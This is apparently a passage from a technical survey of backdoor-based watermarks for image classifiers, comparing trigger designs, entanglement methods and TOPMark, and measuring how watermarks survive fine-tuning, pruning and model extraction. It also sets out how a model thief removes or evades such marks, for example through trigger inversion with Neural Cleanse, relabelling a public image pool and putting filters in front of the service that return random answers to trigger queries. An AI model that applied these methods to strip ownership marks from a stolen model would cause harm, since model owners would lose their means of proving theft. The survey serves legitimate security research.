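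Lee and colleagues nevertheless recommend giving all triggers one label. Noise patterns and unrelated pictures had survived ordinary fine-tuning best, and on CIFAR-10 these triggers lay further from the decision boundary than those of two fragile schemes, so a small shift of the boundary did not reach them. This advice fits poorly with their own results from the method-aware attack, after which the abstract images had a higher match rate than either single-label set on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. A shared label helps the network learn the triggers firmly, but it also gives the thief a single rule to find. It is therefore a reasonable choice against ordinary fine-tuning but a poor one against a thief who knows how such watermarks work.

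The same knowledge can also help a thief who uses the stolen model's answers to train a new model from scratch. On CIFAR-10, when the triggers were unrelated pictures, the new model kept 95.26% of the matches if the thief used only ordinary data and 9.02% if he added his generated pictures. Adding them did not help when the triggers were abstract images, where the new model kept 24% of the matches without them and 27% with them.

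### Reading a pattern out of the weights

A thief who holds the weights may not need to know the method, because trigger inversion computes a trigger pattern from the network itself. This works because a network that has learned to respond to a mark must respond to it on any picture. The thief picks a class and uses the network's gradients to look for the smallest single change that moves most ordinary pictures into that class. In an unmarked network, it takes a large change to make ships, dogs and trucks all come out as "airplane". In a network with a logo backdoor, adding the logo is enough, so the change needed to reach one class is suspiciously small.

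Fu and Li (2023), in *OVLA*, measured this with Neural Cleanse, a published inversion tool. They define the size of a change as the sum of its pixel differences. On CIFAR-10, the tool found a change of size 7.5 that worked on 99.71% of pictures in a network with an ordinary backdoor. In an unmarked network, its best change had size 71.8 and worked on 0.01%. On handwritten digits, the tool found changes that worked on over 99.9% of pictures in both kinds of network, but the change had size 2.2 in the backdoored network and 77.7 in the unmarked one. A large enough change works on almost any network, so the sign of a backdoor is that a small change works.

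A secret pattern can therefore leak even if the owner never shows it to anyone and chose its pixels at random. Randomness protects a secret against guessing because a wrong guess gives the thief no information about the right one. Inversion instead follows the gradient, which shows at each step whether the current pattern is getting closer to the secret one, so the thief doesn't need to know the owner's choices.

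*On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks* notes that inversion only works when the pattern covers a fairly small patch of the picture, and Lee and colleagues point out that inversion tools look for a mark added to ordinary pictures. A set of abstract images with random labels has no shared mark to find. The thief can still compute any number of pictures that the network labels "frog", but he cannot tell whether any of them belongs to the owner.

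*An Information Asymmetry Game for Trigger-based DNN Model Watermarking* tries to put a value on what the owner knows and the thief does not. It treats marking and removal as a game with two moves. The owner first chooses the share ρ of neurons that carry the watermark, the complexity δ of the trigger, and the share γ of triggers in the training data. The thief, who sees only the finished model, then deletes a share k of its neurons, after working out as well as he can which ones respond to the trigger. If W₀ is the match rate before the attack, the match rate W afterwards obeys

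W ≤ W₀ · e^(−ak) + r(δ), with a = γη/ρ.

Here η measures how well the deletions target the watermark. It rises with the thief's search effort and falls as the trigger becomes more complex. The term r(δ) is what remains because the thief reconstructs the trigger imperfectly. Both η and r(δ) reflect unequal knowledge.

Each deletion also costs the thief some accuracy, α, and some effort, c. If he values removing the watermark at β, his best choice is

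k* = (1/a) · ln(βW₀a / (α + c)),

and he deletes nothing if βW₀a is no larger than α + c. He stops when the next deletion would cost him more than it removes.

The experiments behind this are limited. The trigger was a 5 × 5 patch in the corner of CIFAR-10 pictures, always with the same target label. Deleting 5% of the neurons lowered the match rate from 90.39% to 85.04% and accuracy from 79.47% to 78.85%. Deleting about 2%, the calculated best choice for the thief, lowers the match rate by only about two points, which hardly counts as removal. A small patch is also the kind of trigger that inversion recovers most easily, so the small drops in match rate may be due more to this form of pruning than to the value of secrecy.

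The experiments also did not vary the complexity of the trigger, so they cannot show that a more complex one leaves more behind. The fitted values of r(δ) were between 0 and 0.005, or at most half a percentage point. The paper also contradicts itself about ρ. According to its analysis, the watermark is easier to remove when few neurons carry it, but according to its conclusion, such sparse watermarks are more robust. The formula is useful for describing the conflict, but owners cannot yet rely on it for advice.

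### Randomness from a key

If one learned pattern is too easy to recover, the owner needs many independent choices. They could toss coins for every pixel and label and store the results secretly, but a pseudorandom function is more convenient. It takes a secret key and a number and returns a string of bits. Without the key, nobody can tell these bits from coin tosses in a practical amount of time. The owner only has to store the key, since they can use it to compute the same bits again.

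*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* generates its whole trigger set from one key. The key produces 50 inputs, which are geometric shapes for image data and random numbers for speech and sensor data. It also produces their labels, choosing each at random with every class equally likely, regardless of the correct answer or any model's prediction.

As in the running example, an independent model then matches each label with probability 1/C, where C is the number of classes, regardless of which classes it tends to predict. To check this, the researchers ran 36,000 tests on each dataset with keys unrelated to the model. On handwritten digits, they expected false alarms in 0.935% of tests at their looser threshold and observed them in 0.925%.

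They also let an attacker train a competing set of 50 triggers into the marked models. The ordinary neural networks used for comparison still matched between 49.3 and 50 of the owner's triggers on average, and only 18.7 to 31.7 of the attacker's. This is good evidence that one random set barely disturbs another in such networks. Hyperdimensional classifiers retained fewer of the owner's triggers. They store each class in a single long vector, so each new trigger alters the vector that holds the old ones. In the two kinds that had learned the watermark reliably, matches with the owner's triggers fell to between 14 and 38.3 of 50. The largest drops mostly came with a large loss of accuracy, up to 25.2 percentage points.

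The running example shows how much difference a key makes. Suppose first that the owner takes the 100 triggers from a public pool of 1,000 abstract images and gives each a random label. A thief can remove this watermark without guessing which images are triggers, which would be hopeless with about 6 × 10¹³⁹ possible sets. He has the stolen model classify all 1,000 images, then retrains it to give each one a different label. This adds only 2% to the 50,000 ordinary training pictures, and a network can easily memorise that many. Because all 100 triggers are among the relabelled images, the match rate falls towards zero.

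The pool also fails Adi and colleagues' non-overlap condition. Two sets of 100 images drawn from it at random share ten on average, and the chance that they share none is about 1 in 70,000.

Suppose the owner draws a random 128-bit key and generates the triggers from it. A CIFAR-10 picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three 8-bit colour values each, or 24,576 bits in total. A pseudorandom function with 256 bits of output fills one picture in 96 calls, and another call supplies the label. The thief may know this procedure, and he can check a guessed key by generating a few triggers from it and seeing whether the stolen model gives the matching labels. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible keys, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so trying them all at a trillion keys a second would take him about 10¹⁹ years.

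The triggers are only as hard to predict as the key. Each picture contains 24,576 bits, but the thief has to guess only the 128 bits of the key. If the owner had started the generator from an ordinary 32-bit seed, the pictures would look just as random, but the thief would have only about 4.3 billion seeds to try, which takes little more than an hour at a million per second.

Even with a good key, the triggers can look unlike the model's normal inputs. These triggers are all images of coloured static, which customers do not send, so a thief who cannot predict the exact images may still recognise one when it arrives. The triggers also stay secret only until a test discloses them to someone who might pass them on.

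### Triggers picked from the thief's own queries

Unpredictable triggers do not help against extraction, because the thief's own queries will hardly ever include one. In the hyperdimensional study, every extracted copy lost the watermark. The copies of ordinary neural networks matched between 3 and 7.7 of the 50 triggers on average, about as many as expected by chance.

*DAWN* (Szyller, Marchal and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by using the thief's own queries as triggers. The system gives false answers to a small share of customers' queries. Anyone who trains a copy on the answers also trains it on the false ones, and those queries with their false answers become the trigger set.

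The system must choose those queries in a way that customers cannot foresee. For each query x it computes a keyed hash, HMAC-SHA-256, with a secret key K. This is a pseudorandom function in practice, and returns 256 bits. The system reads the first 128 as a number, and gives a false answer if

HMAC(K, x)[first 128 bits] < r · 2¹²⁸,

where r is the share of queries it should falsify. The other 128 bits determine how it shuffles the highest class probabilities in the true answer, so that a wrong class comes out on top. With r at 0.2%, a thief who sends 50,000 pictures to the ten-class classifier gets about 100 false answers back. He knows every picture in the trigger set, because he chose them, but he does not know which 100 they are.

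With a hash instead of fresh random numbers, the same query always gets the same answer. Otherwise a thief could repeat his queries, or compare answers between two accounts, and discard any that disagreed. If the hash is an ordinary one, he could still query two nearly identical pictures. An ordinary hash changes completely when one pixel does, so he might get a false answer for one picture and a true one for the other, and discard both.

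To prevent this, Szyller and colleagues propose hashing a coarse summary of the picture. They take the values from a middle layer of the owner's network and replace each with a bit that records whether it is above or below its usual median. Small changes to a picture should leave most of these bits unchanged, so the answers to the original and altered pictures should agree. They left this step out of their main experiments, which therefore do not show how well it works against a thief who probes for it.

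Szyller and colleagues assume that the thief does not know what answers to expect. This is plausible for someone who needs the owner's model to label his data, but a person who looks at a photograph of a ship labelled "frog" will notice the error. Honest customers also receive false answers, since the system does not try to tell them from thieves. These answers reduce accuracy by between 0.03% and 0.5%, but they give the owner a separate trigger set for every customer, so a match also shows whose account the thief used.

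### A response that appears only with a key

In all the schemes above, the stolen network always responds to its triggers, which is why inversion can find a pattern in it. Fu and Li's method, OVLA, instead trains the network to ignore the triggers until the owner adds a secret key, a set of numbers δ, to its weights θ. The deployed network f(x; θ) gives marked pictures their ordinary labels. The unlocked network f(x; θ + δ) gives them the target label and should still classify ordinary pictures correctly. A trusted authority computes δ from a string the owner submits, so that nobody can design a key to fit a model they want to claim.

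On CIFAR-10, with the key applied to the network's fourth layer, the locked network scored 81.63% on ordinary pictures and gave the target label on 9.97% of marked ones, no more than chance. Once unlocked, it scored 80.51% on ordinary pictures and gave the target label on all marked ones. With the key on the first layer instead, the unlocked network's accuracy dropped to 67.63%. Fu and Li tried 100 random keys on each of three models, and none passed. When they ran Neural Cleanse on the locked CIFAR-10 network, the best change it found had size 31.9 and worked on 0.08% of pictures, so the tool would have classed the network as unmarked.

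The drawback is that the judge needs white-box access to the suspect model to add δ, and trigger sets were meant to make such access unnecessary. Lee and colleagues expect a thief to grant it only in litigation.

Fu and Li prove that the locked network's answers do not determine how the unlocked network behaves, and they present this as protection against a thief who wants to learn the watermark from queries. But it also means that if a thief extracts the model by training a new one on those answers, the owner's key may not unlock the copy.

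## How a model holds its triggers and what that costs in accuracy

The owner puts the triggers into the model by training on them, and ordinary training needs only one extra term for this. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Black-Box Model Ownership Verification through Information Theory*, a paper they revised in 2026, write the quantity to minimise as

E_D[ℓ(f(x), y)] + λ · E_W[ℓ(f(x_w), y_w)].

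The training loss combines the model's average loss on the ordinary training data D with its average loss on the trigger set W. The weight λ sets how much the triggers count.

### Training the triggers in

An owner can also set this balance by choosing how many triggers go into each training batch. Adi and colleagues tried two, four and eight, and two worked best. They suspected that batch normalisation was the reason. This is a kind of layer that rescales its inputs using running estimates of their mean and spread. Adding more triggers to a batch shifts the focus of training towards them and slows convergence.

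Training the triggers in from the start affects accuracy about as little as adding them to a finished model. On CIFAR-10, both marked networks scored slightly higher than the unmarked one. On CIFAR-100, they scored 73.67% and 73.62%, against 74.01% for the unmarked network.

Networks marked from scratch and networks marked after training behave differently when someone later fine-tunes them. Adi and colleagues tested four kinds of fine-tuning, adjusting either the output layer alone or every layer, and either keeping the old output layer or first resetting it to random values. In all four, the networks marked from scratch kept at least as many trigger matches as those marked after training. The networks marked after training did worst on CIFAR-100 when the fine-tuning reset the output layer and adjusted every layer. This difference probably also explains why a rival's trigger set fades while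 the original survives, since a rival always has to mark a finished model.

How many triggers a model keeps after fine-tuning depends largely on how far the new task is from the old one. When Adi and colleagues fine-tuned their ImageNet network on more ImageNet pictures, it still gave the assigned labels for all 100 triggers. After they adapted it to CIFAR-10 and put the old output layer back for the test, it did so for only 24 of them, though that is still far more than the one in a thousand expected by chance with 1,000 classes.

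### Why isolated exceptions fade

Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2020), in *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction*, looked at which neurons a watermarked network uses. They trained a network with a single layer of 32 neurons to read handwritten digits and to give a false label to digits with a white 3 × 3 square in the corner. Digits with the square activated different neurons from ordinary digits, and fewer of them. The network had roughly split into a large part for the task and a small part for the watermark.

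The split explains why a watermark lowers accuracy so little, and why removing one can have just as small an effect. Pruning deletes neurons that ordinary pictures rarely activate, which should include the small part that holds the triggers. Fine-tuning on ordinary data changes the weights without any penalty for losing the triggers. In *Persistence of Backdoor-based Watermarks for Neural Networks*, Ngo, Heng and colleagues (2025) compare this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network that learns a second task loses the first.

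Extraction is worse for the owner, and Jia and colleagues show why with a network small enough to write out. Its inputs are two numbers x₁ and x₂ between 0 and 1, and it should answer 1 if their sum is above 1. The watermark is that it also answers 1 whenever x₂ = −1, a value that ordinary inputs never take. Let R(z) be z if z is positive and 0 otherwise, and let σ be a function that turns positive numbers into probabilities above one half. This network does both jobs:

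y = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1).

For ordinary inputs the expression in brackets comes to x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the task. At x₂ = −1 it comes to x₁, so the answer is 1. Jia and colleagues then trained a copy on the network's answers to ordinary inputs and obtained

y = σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1).

The copy is nearly right on the task, but at x₂ = −1 the bracket is at most −0.04, so the copy answers 0 and the watermark is lost. The original used all its neurons for ordinary inputs, including the one that held the watermark, but this sharing did not transfer the watermark to the copy. The thief never queried the region where the watermark lay.

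*Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* gives the same explanation for the loss of its triggers in extracted copies, but the explanation does not cover every case. When Ngo and colleagues gave pictures of house numbers the single label "airplane", most of the schemes they tried kept a usable match rate in extracted copies of ResNet, a common image classifier design. These match rates are hard to interpret, though, because a network that was not copied could match the shared label by accident.

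Fine-tuning often hides a watermark without erasing it. Ngo and colleagues used five methods to mark CIFAR-10 networks with 200 triggers, then fine-tuned the networks until they matched fewer of the trigger labels. When they continued training on the original data, without any triggers, many of the matches came back, in some cases all of them. Recovery was clearest when the triggers were images of house numbers and poorest when they were pictures with text written across them, where the match rate sometimes fell further.

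Their explanation is that training leaves the weights in a basin, a region where loss is low for both ordinary data and triggers. Gentle fine-tuning moves the weights but keeps them in the basin, and retraining on the original data moves them back. A judge could use this only if someone can retrain the suspect model on the owner's data. Ngo and colleagues suggest having an impartial party do this, or using a service that lets its customers fine-tune the model. The same retraining did not recover the watermark in extracted copies, which start from fresh weights and were never in that basin.

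### Protecting the weights that hold the mark

Namba and Sakuma had found that retraining or pruning removed their relabelled training pictures at once, and they devised exponential weighting in response. They train the network normally and then multiply each weight θᵢ in a layer by

exp(T|θᵢ|) / maxⱼ exp(T|θⱼ|),

where T is a constant. The largest weight keeps its value, and small ones shrink almost to nothing. They train the triggers in with this scaling applied, so the network has to store them in its large weights. Pruning by size deletes the small weights first, and a slight shift makes less difference to a large weight than to a small one.

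Gan and colleagues found that a marked network has many close neighbours, with nearly the same weights, that have lost the watermark. Fine-tuning only has to reach one of them. Their method, which Ngo and colleagues included in their comparison, looks for bad neighbours during training and corrects for them. In outline, it minimises the task loss plus

max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of the trigger loss at weights θ + δ.

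The inner step finds the small change δ that most damages the watermark, and the outer step adjusts θ so that the triggers survive that change. This method did well on a vision transformer, a newer kind of image network, under gentle fine-tuning. None of the five methods consistently beat the others across all trigger types and learning rates.

Bansal and colleagues (2022) went further and offered a certificate, meaning a proof that no change to the weights below a certain size can remove the mark. They use randomised smoothing. The owner adds random noise to all the weights, measures the match rate, and averages over many draws of the noise. Suppose the noise has standard deviation s in every weight and the average match rate is m. If a thief then moves the weights by a total distance d (the square root of the summed squared changes), a standard result for such averages puts the new one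 at no less than

Φ(Φ⁻¹(m) − d/s),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With m at 95%, a thief who moves the weights by d = s leaves an average of at least 74%. At d = 3s the guaranteed minimum is 9%, which is worthless in a ten-class task.

The certificate covers every attack that stays within its radius, including ones nobody has thought of, which no experiment can do. But the radius only limits how far the weights move, while a thief cares about effort and accuracy, and ordinary training can move weights a long way without harming the model. The certified quantity is also an average over noisy versions of the weights, which a judge can compute only with white-box access.

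The certificate does not cover extraction. In *Probabilistically Robust Watermarking of Neural Networks*, Pautov, Bogdanov and colleagues (2024) found that extracted copies with the same design as the original lay at a distance of 45 to 55 from it on CIFAR-10 and about 82 on CIFAR-100. Extracted copies of networks with Bansal and colleagues' watermark matched between 3% and 7.7% of the CIFAR-10 triggers, which is below chance. The certificate also slows training, because each step averages the gradient over many noisy copies of the weights.

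### Tying the mark to the task

A watermark can reach an extracted copy only if the answers to ordinary queries carry it. Jia and colleagues try to do this with entangled watermark embedding (EWE). The owner takes pictures of one class, say the digit 1, adds a small square to each, and labels them as another class, say 9. Training then pushes the network to represent these triggers the same way as real 9s.

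To measure how well the two groups mix, Jia and colleagues use the soft nearest neighbour loss:

SNNL = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ Σ_{j≠i, yⱼ=yᵢ} exp(−‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖²/T) / Σ_{k≠i} exp(−‖xᵢ − xₖ‖²/T) ].

Here xᵢ is the list of numbers that a layer computes for picture i, yᵢ records whether the picture is a trigger or a real 9, and T controls how quickly the influence of distant pictures fades. The fraction is the share of picture i's near neighbours that belong to its own group. If triggers and 9s form separate clusters, the share is close to 1 and the loss close to 0. If the clusters overlap, the share falls and the loss rises. EWE wants overlap, so it subtracts this loss from the usual one:

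L = L_task − κ Σ_l SNNL_l,

with one term for each layer l. The weight κ sets how much accuracy the owner will risk for a tighter mixture. The owner applies the extra terms only to occasional batches of triggers and real 9s, and trains on ordinary batches with κ at zero.

The position of the square also matters. A horizontal line near the top of a 1 makes it look like a 7, so if the target label were 7, an unmarked network would give that label too. EWE therefore puts the mark where the entanglement loss is most sensitive to it. It can also alter the triggers slightly to make an unmarked network less likely to give the target label.

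Jia and colleagues tested entanglement against an attacker who knows the training images and the network's architecture but not the watermark. Across six combinations of dataset and architecture, the extracted copies gave the target label on triggers an average of 38 percentage points more often than unmarked networks did. For networks marked without entanglement, the difference was 6 points. The entangled networks lost 0.81 percentage points of accuracy on average and about 3 at most. The hardest case was CIFAR-10, where the marked network gave the target label only 26 points more often than an unmarked one, and its copy 19 points more often.

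Later tests of EWE gave widely different results. Pautov and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 copies matched 51% of triggers when the thief received full probabilities and 36% when the thief saw only labels. The rate was 1.6% if the thief also trained on the correct labels, although a thief with a large labelled collection has less reason to steal. *MEA-Defender* (Lv, Ma and colleagues, 2024) reports a rate of 3.37% when the copy had a different design from the original.

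Lv and colleagues build their triggers entirely out of the task's own pictures. In their CIFAR-10 example, the owner crops a picture of an airplane, pastes it onto a picture of a car according to a secret layout, and labels the result "bird". The thief's own queries will contain airplanes and cars, so they cover the features that make up a trigger. Training combines three aims with the ordinary task:

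- The output probabilities for a trigger should resemble those for airplanes and for cars.
- The top class for a trigger should nevertheless be "bird".
- Airplanes and cars combined in any other way should keep one of their true labels, so that a thief who mixes pictures at random does not stumble on the watermark.

The first two aims conflict. Fixed weights on the losses did not balance them well, so Lv and colleagues recalculate the weights during training. The watermark then transfers much better than EWE's. The match rate averaged 82.84% in copies of ordinary classifiers, and it still averaged about 64% when the thief's network had a different design from the owner's. The watermark even survived when the thief queried with general object photographs from the Caltech-256 collection, which were the wrong kind of picture. The resulting copy matched 65% of the triggers, although it classified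 only 22.5% of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, too few to be useful.

Kim and colleagues (2023) kept the individually mislabelled pictures and worked on the space around them. Their margin-based method shifts each trigger, within a small distance, to the point where the network is least inclined to give the target label, and trains on the shifted version:

min over θ of max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ℓ(f_θ(x_w + δ), y_w).

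This resembles what Gan and colleagues do, except that the disturbance is in the picture instead of the weights. A neighbourhood around each trigger ends up with the target label. Pautov and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 copies matched 82% of these triggers when the thief received probabilities, 51% when the thief received only labels, and 32% when the copy had a different design.

An owner can also simulate the theft in advance. *T2S* describes an earlier method, SSW, which repeatedly trains a stand-in for the stolen copy on the marked model's answers, then alters the triggers so that the stand-in responds to them. The altered triggers may also work on models that were not copied, so SSW has to check them against independently trained networks. *T2S* keeps the triggers fixed and instead adjusts the owner's model, guided by the stand-in's loss on the triggers. This suits an owner who draws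 triggers from a secret key, because altering them would move them away from the random draw.

### Where the accuracy goes

Hu and colleagues compared several of these schemes on CIFAR-10, all with the same 18-layer ResNet design and a thief who holds 20% of the training data. They report a detection rate instead of a match rate. This is the share of 20 marked networks that still pass a decision threshold after an attack, with the threshold set so that at most one of 20 unmarked networks would pass. The pruning attack in the table removes a fifth of the neurons.

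| Scheme | Accuracy | Detected after fine-tuning | Detected after pruning | Detected after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 94.6% | | | |
| Unrelated images (Adi and colleagues) | 94.1% | 20% | 95% | 20% |
| Logos (Jialong Zhang and colleagues) | 94.2% | 5% | 0% | 10% |
| EWE (Jia and colleagues) | 91.5% | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| MEA-Defender (Lv and colleagues) | 76.9% | 100% | 0% | 100% |

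The schemes that best survive fine-tuning and distillation also reduce accuracy the most, but this pattern does not hold for pruning. Hu and colleagues prove that if triggers and ordinary inputs never overlap, some network could represent everything the task needs while keeping no information about the trigger labels. They conclude that these watermarks are easy to prune away, but the proof shows only that such a network exists. Their pruning attack found one for the logos but not for the unrelated images, and it also removed MEA-Defender, whose triggers do overlap with the task.

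MEA-Defender lowers accuracy substantially in every measurement, but the size of the loss is uncertain. With the same network design, Zhu, Liang and colleagues measured 85.03% accuracy in *Reliable Model Watermarking*, while Hu and colleagues measured 76.9%.

Zhu and colleagues also found how such marks get into the copy. A normally trained network of this design labels nearly all of its own training pictures correctly, but the margin-based network got only 88.46% right and MEA-Defender 95.31%. In the extraction test the attacker's queries were those same training pictures, so many of the errors went into the copy's training data. When they removed the misclassified pictures from the queries, the copies' match rate fell from 78.6% to 53.4% for the margin-based scheme and from 87.8% to 30.4% for MEA-Defender. Much of the robustness had come from the model's errors on ordinary pictures near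 the triggers.

They call this the robustness pitfall, and built a deliberately crude scheme to demonstrate it. They took unaltered pictures from one CIFAR-100 class, labelled them as another class, and trained on them after every ordinary batch. In the extreme case, the network gave the whole source class the wrong label, and the extracted copy matched the triggers almost perfectly. Overall accuracy fell by only about 1%, because that class makes up 1% of the pictures. An owner who looks only at overall accuracy would consider this a great success, even though the model fails customers who need that class.

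Hu and colleagues made 250 triggers by rotating pictures from a single CIFAR-10 class. Accuracy fell from 93.83% to 82.52% when all the triggers got the same wrong label, but only to 91.55% when each got a random label. The 11-point loss is about what a ten-class model would lose by misclassifying every image in one class, which suggests that the network had applied the false label to the rest of the class.

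| Labels | Accuracy | Match rate before attack | After fine-tuning | After distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed wrong label | 82.52% | 95.47% | 10.13% | 46.53% |
| Random labels | 91.55% | 92.27% | 16.13% | 13.07% |

An unmarked network matched 9.20%, so fine-tuning nearly erased both marks, and only the fixed label partly survived distillation. Ngo and colleagues labelled their triggers "airplane" and found that a fixed label usually survived fine-tuning better than varied ones. Their method spreads triggers over other kinds of picture, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but neither supports a general rule that a single label lasts longer.

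Adi and colleagues warn that accuracy drops if the trigger set grows too large, which limits how many separate sets an owner can embed for use in successive disputes. But at the sizes tested here, how closely the triggers resemble ordinary pictures seems to matter more than how many there are. Accuracy fell 11 points with 250 triggers, only half a percent of the CIFAR-10 training data, when they all came from one class and had the same wrong label. Adi and colleagues found no measurable loss with a hundred unrelated images.

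### Is there a limit on what a label can carry?

Hu and colleagues argue that the trade-off is unavoidable as long as the judge sees only the model's chosen class. They call it a capacity crisis and express it as a bound:

I(Ŷ; Y_w | Y_sem) ≤ log C − I(Ŷ; Y_sem).

Ŷ is the class the model outputs, Y_sem the true class, Y_w the target label, and C the number of classes. I(A; B) is mutual information, the number of bits B reveals about A. With C = 10, an answer can carry at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Bits that identify the true class can't also carry the watermark, so the capacity left for an independent mark shrinks to zero as the model's answers become perfectly accurate.

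The inequality is sound. Once the true class is known, the model's answer can reveal no more about the watermark than the uncertainty that remains in the answer. The inequality's implications depend on which inputs it averages over. If it averages over the triggers alone, it means only that a model cannot label a ship both correctly and incorrectly.

Applied to all inputs, the bound leaves ample room for triggers. In the running example, 100 triggers beside 50,000 ordinary pictures need at most 0.2% of 3.3 bits, or under 0.007 bits per picture on average. A ten-class model with 94% accuracy and evenly spread errors leaves about 0.5 bits unused, so it can memorise a hundred exceptions without losing accuracy. Accuracy falls when the mark has to spread to the pictures around the triggers to reach a copy of the model, but the bound does not establish that this loss is unavoidable.

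Hu and colleagues also assume that the target label is unrelated to the true class. The two do not conflict when the trigger is an abstract image, which has no true class, or when the target label is correct.

Their remedy, TOPMark, is useful whether or not the bound is tight. Many services return the probabilities of the k most likely classes, which carry far more information than the top class alone, and TOPMark hides the mark in these probabilities. Suppose the owner of the ten-class classifier makes a trigger by rotating a photograph of a ship. The model should still classify it as a ship. A secret key divides the other classes into two groups, and the trigger's hidden label, 0 or 1, determines which group should receive the higher average probability. The judge compares the two averages and checks whether the result matches the hidden label.

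The division comes from a hash of the owner's identity, the model's identity and the key. The decoding rule has no adjustable parts, so a claimant cannot tune it until somebody else's model appears to carry the mark.

On CIFAR-10, the marked networks matched the 94.6% accuracy of unmarked ones, and the largest drop in accuracy across six image, text and tabular datasets was 0.3 percentage points. TOPMark's average detection rate after attack was 99.5%. When the service returned at least three probabilities, results were close to those with the full list. The mark weakened on CIFAR-100 when the thief trained a copy on labels alone. Detection fell to 55%, but the copy was 52.5% accurate, compared with 75.6% for the original.

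TOPMark has two drawbacks for the owner. An independent model matches a hidden label half the time, so each trigger is weaker evidence than one with a target label among ten classes. The thief also controls what the service returns. Hu and colleagues found that adding random noise to the outputs ruined accuracy before it removed the mark. But a service that returns only the name of the top class gives the judge no probabilities to compare, and most of its customers might not mind.

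Pautov and colleagues lose no accuracy because they don't change the model, which effectively makes their method a fingerprint. They blend pairs of held-out pictures and keep a blend if the finished model and 64 randomly disturbed versions of it all assign it to the same third class. On CIFAR-10, copies of the model gave the same label as the original on between 74% and 85% of these triggers. But networks trained independently on the same data did so on between 53% and 58%, because they make many of the same mistakes.

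They also offer a probabilistic guarantee for the match rate of disturbed versions. With 100 triggers at 95% confidence each, the guarantee holds with a probability of at least 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the owner can hardly rely on it.

### A marked model is easier to fool

Memorising triggers can also do harm that accuracy on ordinary pictures does not measure. Zhu and colleagues argue that a network that memorises wrong labels learns shortcuts, which an attacker can exploit to cause errors even without knowing the triggers. They tested this on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, with two attacks. One makes the same change to every picture, altering at most 200 pixels (under 0.5% of the image). The other computes a separate change of at most 50 pixels for each picture.

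| Network | Accuracy | Fooled by one shared change | Fooled by a change for each picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 98.32% | 2.44% | 32.36% |
| EWE (Jia and colleagues) | 95.92% | 83.20% | 84.76% |
| Randomised smoothing (Bansal and colleagues) | 97.24% | 71.04% | 72.48% |
| MEA-Defender (Lv and colleagues) | 87.92% | 67.08% | 80.08% |
| Margin-based (Kim and colleagues) | 89.80% | 12.28% | 38.88% |

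The first attack barely works on an unmarked network but works on most pictures in three of the four marked ones. The attacker does not need to find the owner's mark, because any small change that activates the same shortcut is enough. EWE's target class became a weak point, with pictures from many other classes misclassified as belonging to it.

The margin-based scheme looks much better partly because its training includes a form of adversarial training, which makes any network harder to fool. When Zhu and colleagues gave an unmarked network adversarial training too, it was consistently more robust than the margin-based one. They also showed that randomly mislabelled pictures leave a shortcut in the network. They computed a single pattern that accounted for the false labels, and adding it to new pictures caused far more errors than adding random noise did.

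An attacker without the weights can work on an extracted copy. Input changes computed on a copy of an MEA-Defender network fooled the original 47.88% of the time, compared with 15.88% for changes computed on an ordinary network. A copy is more useful to such an attacker when the watermark transfers to it more reliably.

Zhu and colleagues conclude that owners should give up wrong labels. They use a diffusion model, which generates pictures by removing noise step by step, to make realistic pictures that classifiers get wrong, and train the owner's network to label them correctly. They also train the network to be easy to imitate, by making its probabilities less extreme and its answers stable when part of a picture is missing. The network scored 98.00% on Imagenette. The shared change fooled it 2.52% of the time and the separate changes 21.20% of the time, both lower rates than for the unmarked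 network. After extraction, their method did better than the four schemes in the table on all three image collections tested.

The objection to frontier stitching applies here too, since a good enough independent model may also give the right answers. Zhu and colleagues address this with a control set of similar pictures that the marked network still gets wrong. They score a model by its match rate on the triggers minus its accuracy on the controls, so a model that is simply good at hard pictures should do well on both and score near zero. Their unmarked networks scored between −1% and 0.2%.

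## How a thief recognises trigger queries and how they are made to blend in

A thief does not have to remove a watermark if he can keep the judge's queries from reaching the stolen model. He puts a filter in front of the model that passes on ordinary queries and answers suspicious ones in some other way. The model would still match all 100 triggers if the judge could query it directly, but the judge can query only the service. Lee and colleagues call this an evasion attack. Hitaj and Mancini (2018) point out in *Have You Stolen My Model?* that refusing to answer would arouse suspicion, so their filter returns a random class.

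The filter looks for something different in each kind of trigger:

- Abstract images, noise and pictures from another task are unlike anything customers send.
- A logo or a line of text is an odd patch on an otherwise normal picture.
- Pictures beside the decision boundary carry the faint, regular changes that the gradient method leaves behind.
- A relabelled training picture has normal pixels, but the model's answer contradicts what the picture plainly shows.

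### How many triggers the filter has to catch

Suppose the stolen model matches a share m of the triggers, the filter catches a share d of them, and a random answer happens to be the target label with probability p. The judge then sees a match rate of

(1 − d)m + dp.

In the running example, m is 1 and p is 0.1. If the filter catches 98 of the 100 triggers, the other two match and about ten of the 98 match by luck, for a total of about 12, which an innocent model could easily reach. If the filter catches 60, the total is 40 + 6 = 46, far too many for chance. The thief therefore needs a filter that catches nearly every trigger, unless he also weakens the watermark. If fine-tuning has already cut the match rate to 72%, a filter that catches 60 triggers lowers it to about 35%.

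Measurements fit the formula well. *DeepTracer* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested a filter that caught 37.12% of the triggers for a classifier of clothing pictures. The formula predicts a match rate of 66.6%, and the measured rate was 66.47%.

The filter also flags some ordinary queries by mistake and gives them random answers. If the model is 93% accurate, it loses about 0.8 percentage points of accuracy for every 1% of ordinary queries flagged. Out of a million ordinary queries, a filter that flags 1% gives about 8,300 customers a wrong answer they would not otherwise have had, in order to spoil the answers to 100 triggers.

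The judge can also catch a careless thief by sending the same trigger several times. A classifier normally gives the same picture the same answer, but a thief who picks a new random answer for each query will usually give different ones.

### Filters that researchers have built

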